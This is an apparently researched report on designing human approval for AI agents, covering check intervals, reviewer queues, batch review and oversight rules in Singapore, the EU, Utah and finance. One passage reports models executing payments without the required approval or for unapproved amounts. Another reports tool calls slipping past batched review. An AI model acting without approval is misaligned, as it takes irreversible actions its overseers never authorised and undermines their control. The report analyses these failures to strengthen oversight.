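*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a simpler formula. In it, ε is the chance of an error in each step, and c is the effort a check takes, measured in steps. The harness checks the work every k steps, and if the check finds an error, the agent redoes all k steps.

One attempt at a segment costs k + c and is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^k, so a segment needs 1/(1 − ε)^k attempts on average. The cost per finished step is therefore:

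(1 + c/k) / (1 − ε)^k

When errors are rare and checks are cheap, this is close to 1 + c/k + εk. Here c/k is the cost of checking, which falls as the interval grows, and εk is the cost of redoing work, which rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

k = √(c/ε)

With c at 4 and ε at 1%, k is √400, or 20. The exact formula gives 18, but the difference hardly matters:

| Check every | Cost per finished step |
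|---|---|
| 5 steps | 1.89 |
| 10 steps | 1.55 |
| 18 steps | 1.46 |
| 20 steps | 1.47 |
| 40 steps | 1.64 |
| 100 steps | 2.84 |

An interval half or twice the best length adds only about 6% to 12%, so a company can use the rule with a rough estimate of the error rate. It can also use the rule to judge a fixed interval. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), for example, an agent has to review its results before reporting if it has made 10 tool calls or worked for five minutes. Ten steps is the best interval if a check takes as much work as one step and 1% of steps go wrong.

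*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. For recoverable work, this should probably happen slowly, because the interval between checks should grow with the square root of the average time between errors. An agent therefore has to make a quarter as many errors before the interval should double.

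Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra, which worked through chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers and got 4.9% of the steps wrong. They counted each check as the work of 1, 4 or 16 steps. Of the intervals they tried, 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively required the least total work, as they had predicted. Some calculations were much harder than others, so the errors were not evenly spread, but the predictions still held.

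### What the rule assumes

The most important assumption is that the checker misses nothing. In the test with GPT-6 Astra, the checker was an ordinary program that could calculate the right answer for each segment, which few checkers of invoices or code can do.

Suppose the checker of the 200-entry account catches 80% of faulty segments and never rejects a sound one. With a check every 20 entries, the finished account has a 35% chance of containing an error, compared with 87% if nobody checks. Checking every five entries lowers the chance only to 34%, unless the checker also becomes more accurate with less to read. If too many errors get through, a better checker would help the company more than extra checks.

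The rule also assumes that a check takes the same time however much work it covers. If the time is purely proportional to the number of steps, waiting saves nothing and the best choice is to check every step. Human review usually falls in between, since a person has to open the records and recall the task before reading any entries. If a check takes as long as four steps of work, plus half a step for each entry, the best interval is about 15 steps.

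Finally, the 20-step interval assumes that the agent redoes the whole segment after an error. If the checker can point to the first wrong step, as people did in Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent redoes only about half the segment on average. Ignoring diagnosis time, this lengthens the best interval by a factor of √2, to about 28 steps.

### When reviewers have a queue

The cost of a check depends on what else is waiting for the reviewer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI drafts as they arrive. Let θ be the cost of an hour of review, including the delay to everything behind it in the queue, K the loss from an error that gets through, and κ the rate at which review removes errors. Review is worthwhile only if the chance of an error in the draft is above:

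θ / (κK)

A longer queue raises θ, which raises this threshold. In the paper's illustration, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 25% chance of containing an error would have been reviewed before the change but not after it. In this model, even perfectly attentive reviewers would check less, and any habituation would reduce checking further.

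A small example shows how faster agents can cause this. A reviewer has 360 minutes a day, and agents deliver 60 cases at random times. Each review takes five minutes on average, so the reviewer is busy 83% of the time. If ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy and review times vary about as much as their average, the average wait is:

ρ / (1 − ρ) × average review time

This gives 25 minutes. With 68 cases a day it would be 85 minutes, and at 72 the queue would grow without limit.

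Now suppose the agents become twice as fast and deliver 120 cases. To stay 83% busy, the reviewer can spend only two and a half minutes on each. Suppose also that 5% of cases contain an error, and that every two and a half minutes of review catches half of the errors that remain.

| | 60 cases a day | 120 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per case | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Errors caught | 75% | 50% |
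| Errors that get through each day | 0.75 | 3 |
| Average wait | 25 minutes | 12.5 minutes |

When the number of cases doubles, four times as many errors get through but the average wait falls by half, so a manager who tracked only speed would see an improvement.

The reviewer could instead spend five minutes on each of the 60 riskiest cases and approve the rest without review. This catches more errors if those 60 cases contain more than two-thirds of the errors, which depends on how well a critic can rank the cases by risk.

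Errors that get through can also create extra work later. In another illustration by Bartolucci and Vivo, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 to 51 minutes, but a few tasks return for long repairs. These repairs make waits longer unless the team was already busy more than about 76% of the time.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long requests wait. Above that load, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. In the example, a limit of 60 cases a day would keep reviews at five minutes, but the company would gain nothing from the faster agents until it hired a second reviewer.

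### What the agent can do while it waits

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that lets an agent do other tasks while it waits for the reviewer. The system saves the held action with all its details and, if the reviewer approves, resumes from where it paused.

While it waits for approval, the agent should not do anything irreversible that depends on the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a rejection may otherwise arrive after the effects have occurred. The harness has to enforce this, because models do not reliably wait. Rupawalla audited nine Bank-World tasks that required approval, counting attempts in which a model acted without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved. Gemini 4 Argon did so in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it took the action, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67.

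Continuing with recoverable work while waiting for a check is often worthwhile. If the agent rebuilding the account processes one entry a minute and a check of its last 20 entries takes 25 minutes to come back, it could process another 25 entries in that time. At a 1% error rate, there is an 18% chance that the check finds a mistake and those 25 entries are wasted, so the average loss is fewer than five entries.

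An agent can also have reason to ask sooner if it has other work to do while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that sometimes lack information and share one person who can answer their questions. An agent that asks early can work on other parts of its task until the answer arrives, or keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. The best order for the questions depends on all the waiting tasks. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took this into account had a simulated cost 18% to 31% lower on average than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that people's answers are always right, and it covers requests for information, which, unlike approval, an agent can sometimes find elsewhere.

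An approval can also go out of date while the approved action waits in the queue. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an invoice payment that someone approves shortly before the company blocks the supplier. In its design, blocking the supplier cancels the approval, so the payment needs to be approved again.

### Reviewing in batches

Frequent short waits are hard on people too. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily. Those who stayed to watch an agent often felt they were wasting time, and those who switched to something else lost their focus. Batches let a person review many items in one sitting. If opening the records takes four minutes and reading each draft payment takes one, reviewing 20 payments separately takes 100 minutes, while reviewing them in one batch takes 24.

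Checking work in batches suits separate invoices better than a chain of dependent steps. A mistake in one invoice usually leaves the others intact, so waiting until the afternoon to check them does little harm as long as no payment is late. In a dependent chain such as the 200-entry account, a larger batch means a longer interval between checks, so an early mistake spoils more work.

The software has to hold every action in the batch until the person has answered. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared batched review with review of each tool call at the moment it runs. Both worked when calls took the normal route to the tools, but batched review failed in four of six workflows when calls took a more direct route. Three calls ran before anyone was asked, and one ran after a rejection. Review of each call worked every time.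 An invoice system could therefore show the approver 20 payments on one screen but have the harness check for a separate approval just before it executes each payment.

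## How do laws and regulated professions place human approval?

Laws and professional rules seldom require a person to approve everything an AI system does. Singapore advises companies to require human approval before high-stakes and irreversible actions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people can oversee and stop high-risk systems, but they will have to confirm only one kind of result before anyone acts on it. In Utah, a physician approves an AI system's prescriptions for the first 100 patients, and after that physicians check prescriptions once the system has issued them.

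### Singapore's four kinds of checkpoint

Singapore's framework for AI agents is guidance, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. The country's digital ministry launched it in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as recommending measures "while emphasising that humans are ultimately accountable". Version 1.5 followed in May, with an update in June. In it, IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval in four situations:

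- **High stakes:** editing sensitive data, or making a final decision in a field such as healthcare or law.
- **Irreversible actions:** permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour:** for example, an agent opens a database unrelated to its work, or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits that users set:** for example, purchases above a certain amount.

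Under this list, the invoice system would need human approval before changing bank details, making payments or emailing suppliers. The expected-loss rule also required approval for the first two, but under the invented figures, reviewing each email cost more than it saved. Because the list is based on the type of action rather than the size of the likely loss, a company that followed it literally would use its approvers' time on routine emails.

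IMDA also advises that the approval request be short and make the risk clear, without long logs. For a complex plan, the approver may need to edit the plan, not just approve or reject it. For high-risk actions, a company can ask for a written reason before the person either approves or rejects, so that rejecting isn't the harder choice. If the approval system fails or no supervisor is reachable, the action should not run.

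IMDA suggests auditing approvers by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond, although both measures are hard to interpret without planted errors. It also suggests looking for people whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This comparison still works when agents improve, because everyone's rejection rate should fall and a person who rejects far less than colleagues with similar cases will still stand out. However, it can't detect a whole team that approves by habit.

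One of the framework's case studies covers CodeBuddy, a coding agent that Tencent's engineers use. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. It needs approval to edit them, which lasts for the session. It also needs approval to run shell commands, and although this tool is more powerful, the approval can be permanent for the project or command. To compensate, Tencent uses a monitor that requires fresh approval for suspicious commands, even if the developer has already allowed similar ones. In the case study's example, a developer has allowed a command that fetches documentation, and a later version fetches the same page but also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy also explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. The case study gives no figures on whether these explanations help developers catch more errors.

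In another case study, human approval comes earlier. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that fixes which employee records the agent can use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those terms. The director makes one careful decision a month, and the limits hold even if nobody is watching. But the ceiling doesn't reveal an overpayment small enough to keep the total below it.

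### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies only to *high-risk* AI systems. These include tools that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The invoice system is probably not high-risk, because paying a company's suppliers is not among the listed uses.

The main duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

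As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

None of these is an approval gate. A system could act first and still comply if someone was monitoring it and could intervene, as long as that was enough for the risks involved. Being able to reverse an output does little good when the action is irreversible, so proportionate oversight of such actions would probably require an approval gate. Article 14 does not state this explicitly, and leaves the provider to determine which measures are appropriate.

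The provider only has to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system, and an overseer who is aware of it can still miss an error.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement for *effective* oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment, such as planting errors, to find out whether the overseer would press it in time.

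Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each of them catches half of all false matches and their errors are independent, a quarter get through instead of half. That benefit shrinks if the second person sees the first one's approval and relies on it. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

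### The new dates

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed it:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, the delay resulted from late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. These problems left providers with a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected.

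A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company could therefore use an older recruitment system for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Developers of AI agents often replace the underlying model, so whether an older agent has to comply will largely depend on whether that counts as a significant change in design.

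### Utah's first 100 patients

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that some patients are already receiving prescriptions this way. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians' review has three stages. The last column below shows the highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, if every case up to then had been correct.

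| Patients | What a physician does | Can the review stop a wrong prescription? | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes | 3.0% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | No, only correct it | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | No, and most cases get no review | Depends on the sample |

The limits of 3.0% and 0.6% come from Lonkar's formula for a clean record. A hundred clean cases can therefore rule out a very bad system, but they can't show that a system is very good, because one that gets 1% of prescriptions wrong has a 37% chance of passing the first stage without an error. A single error in the first 100 would raise the upper limit to about 4.7%.

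The calculation also assumes the physician notices every error. If physicians catch only half of the wrong prescriptions, 100 approvals without an objection rule out only error rates above about 5.9%. Lonkar recommends recording four outcomes of human review separately: errors the reviewer corrects, errors the reviewer accepts, correct outputs the reviewer changes unnecessarily, and ambiguous cases that go to someone else. A count of approvals includes both accepted errors and correct prescriptions. To tell them apart, a second physician would have to recheck some approved cases without seeing the first decision.

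An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, requires more evidence. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew that class on its own, and about 10% of later renewals are randomly selected for a safety review. A clean record of 250 cases puts an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate for each class. Nolla's 100 patients are spread over its whole list of treatments. If the list had five treatments with 20 patients each, the limit for any one treatment would be about 14%.

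Fewer cases may be enough for acne, because a patient can usually stop using a cream that causes irritation. The larger concern is a rare but serious mistake. If one prescription in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 did.

The weekly sample is instead meant to detect a change. Suppose the system treats 200 patients a week and a physician checks 20 of them. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, the first week's sample has a 64% chance of including an error. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is 18%. A sample can therefore reveal a sudden failure within a few weeks but could miss a small decline for months. After a major update, it would be safer to return to the first stage, because the clean record applies only to the old version.

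The legal terms add safeguards that don't depend on a physician's attention. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts for 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. All parties must agree in writing to any change to the proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. The agreement also says that it is not an endorsement by the state.

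The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the incidents so far were rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" in a comparison with supervising clinicians' decisions. This is reassuring about the cases the clinicians noticed, but the comparison can't include errors they missed.

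The finance department could release its payment agent in similar stages, but based on the earlier figures, the first stage would need about 1,000 clean payments instead of 100. Nolla's second stage is also a poor fit for payments, because a review after the transfer comes too late. It would work better for matching invoices, where mistakes are easy to correct later.

### Advice that waits for a physician

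Google tested a design that keeps the approval gate for every patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system called g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. The consultation works like this:

1. The agent asks about the patient's symptoms and history.
2. It writes up the case for a physician, with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
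3. A primary care physician reviews the material on a purpose-built screen, edits it if necessary, and decides whether to authorise it.
4. Only then does the patient receive the advice.

The physician doesn't have to be present during the interview, so one person can review several cases in a row. The patient waits longer for an answer, but no unapproved advice reaches them if the agent respects its limits. That depends on the model's behaviour, because the agent could reveal a diagnosis during the conversation.

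The researchers compared g-AMIE with a group of primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, both working under the same restriction. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, and an overseeing physician reviewed the results from all three. Evaluators rated g-AMIE higher than both groups for taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans. The final decisions after the physician's review were also better with g-AMIE.

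The researchers acknowledge that the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who do not normally interview patients without giving advice. It also measures the agent and the overseeing physician together, so better final decisions could come from better drafts even if the physician corrected very little. To measure what the physician's review adds, the researchers would have to compare the drafts before and after review, or plant errors in some of them. Actors with scripted conditions are easier cases than real patients, who may forget symptoms or have several illnesses.

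The division of the work is the useful part for the invoice system. A worker agent could collect documents from a supplier and prepare a change of bank details at any hour, but it could not save the change or confirm it to the supplier until a member of staff had phoned the number already on record.

### When approval counts as a safeguard in finance

Hsu and colleagues note that US banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. Hsu, a former acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, and his co-authors propose a standard record for each agent that a financial firm uses. The proposal is a non-binding working draft, but it sets a stricter test for human approval than either Singapore's framework or Article 14.

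The record assigns each agent a level of autonomy from T0 to T4. A T0 tool only reads or suggests, while a T4 agent acts within fixed limits without approval. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly which resource it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

To claim T2, a firm needs more than an approval button in its software. Its logs must show that reviewers take time over requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. The firm can add to this evidence by planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Without the evidence from its logs, the agent counts as T3. The firm then has to show that the agent is reliable with much less supervision, and can't cite the approver as a check on every action.

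A firm would need to plant enough errors to make this test meaningful. If it required evidence, at 95% confidence, that reviewers catch more than half of errors, they would have to catch at least 15 out of 20 planted errors. Catching 14, or 70%, would not be enough, because a team that catches only half of errors on average would catch 14 or more about 6% of the time.

The evidence behind the record can meet one of three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the firm compiles the record from its own documents and settings without testing anything. At the second, the firm runs its own tests on the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor runs them. A gate that exists only in a written policy can therefore appear in a first-level record, but the firm has to label it as untested. New tools, wider permissions or a different model can invalidate the record.

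The draft also sorts actions into 12 classes, largely by how reversible they are. The invoice steps would probably fall into these:

| Step | Class of action | Reversibility in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Read or retrieve | Not applicable |
| Match it to an order | Analyse or compute | Not applicable |
| Change stored bank details | Write to an internal system | Reversible |
| Draft the payment | Draft for a person | Fully reversible |
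| Execute the payment | Move funds | Irreversible |
| Email the supplier | External communication | Hard to reverse |

A firm that placed approval gates by class alone would leave out the most valuable one, on the change of bank details. As an internal edit, that change looks safer than an email, but it had the largest expected loss of the six steps because later payments rely on the new number. The draft partly allows for this by recording separate factors, such as the impact on customers, and by examining what several agents can do together.

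### Can required oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He found two flaws. The first is that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong.

The second flaw follows from the first. Requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can make it seem safe enough for an agency to adopt, even if it would be unacceptable for the algorithm to decide alone, for example because it is inaccurate or unfair. If the person then corrects few of its errors, the public gets nearly the same decisions as the algorithm would make alone, but with less opposition to them. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the person who approved the decision. On this view, a weak safeguard can be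 worse than none, because without it the agency might not have adopted the algorithm.

Green would still allow people to oversee algorithms, but he would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

The best reply is that imperfect oversight can still prevent serious harm. In the invented bank-details example, an approval gate saves money if the approver catches more than 7.5% of errors. People affected by a mistake can also appeal to someone with the power to override the system. If an agency drops the requirement for human oversight, it may run the same system with nobody able to intervene. Requiring strong evidence first could delay systems that make fewer errors than the officials they would assist.

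This reply answers the claim that weak oversight is useless, but it doesn't fully answer Green's second point. The savings from the gate are calculated on the assumption that the company would use the agent anyway. If the company uses the agent only because of the gate, the right comparison is with the old process, and a 7.5% catch rate could leave the company much worse off. Suppose employees who change bank details by hand make errors in 0.2% of cases and the agent does so in 1%. Even if an approver catches half of the agent's errors, two and a half times as many remain as before.

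The dispute is therefore mostly about who must prove what, and when. Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but the problem Green describes can still occur if nobody measures the results. The proposal by Hsu and colleagues comes closer to Green's standard because it counts an approval only when the logs support it, though it includes no public review. Utah's pilot collects evidence before loosening control, but most of the medical board objected to the earlier pilot in which the state took the same approach. Utah's terms are stronger on blame than a human-approval requirement alone, because Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from its system's prescriptions, whether or not a physician approved them.
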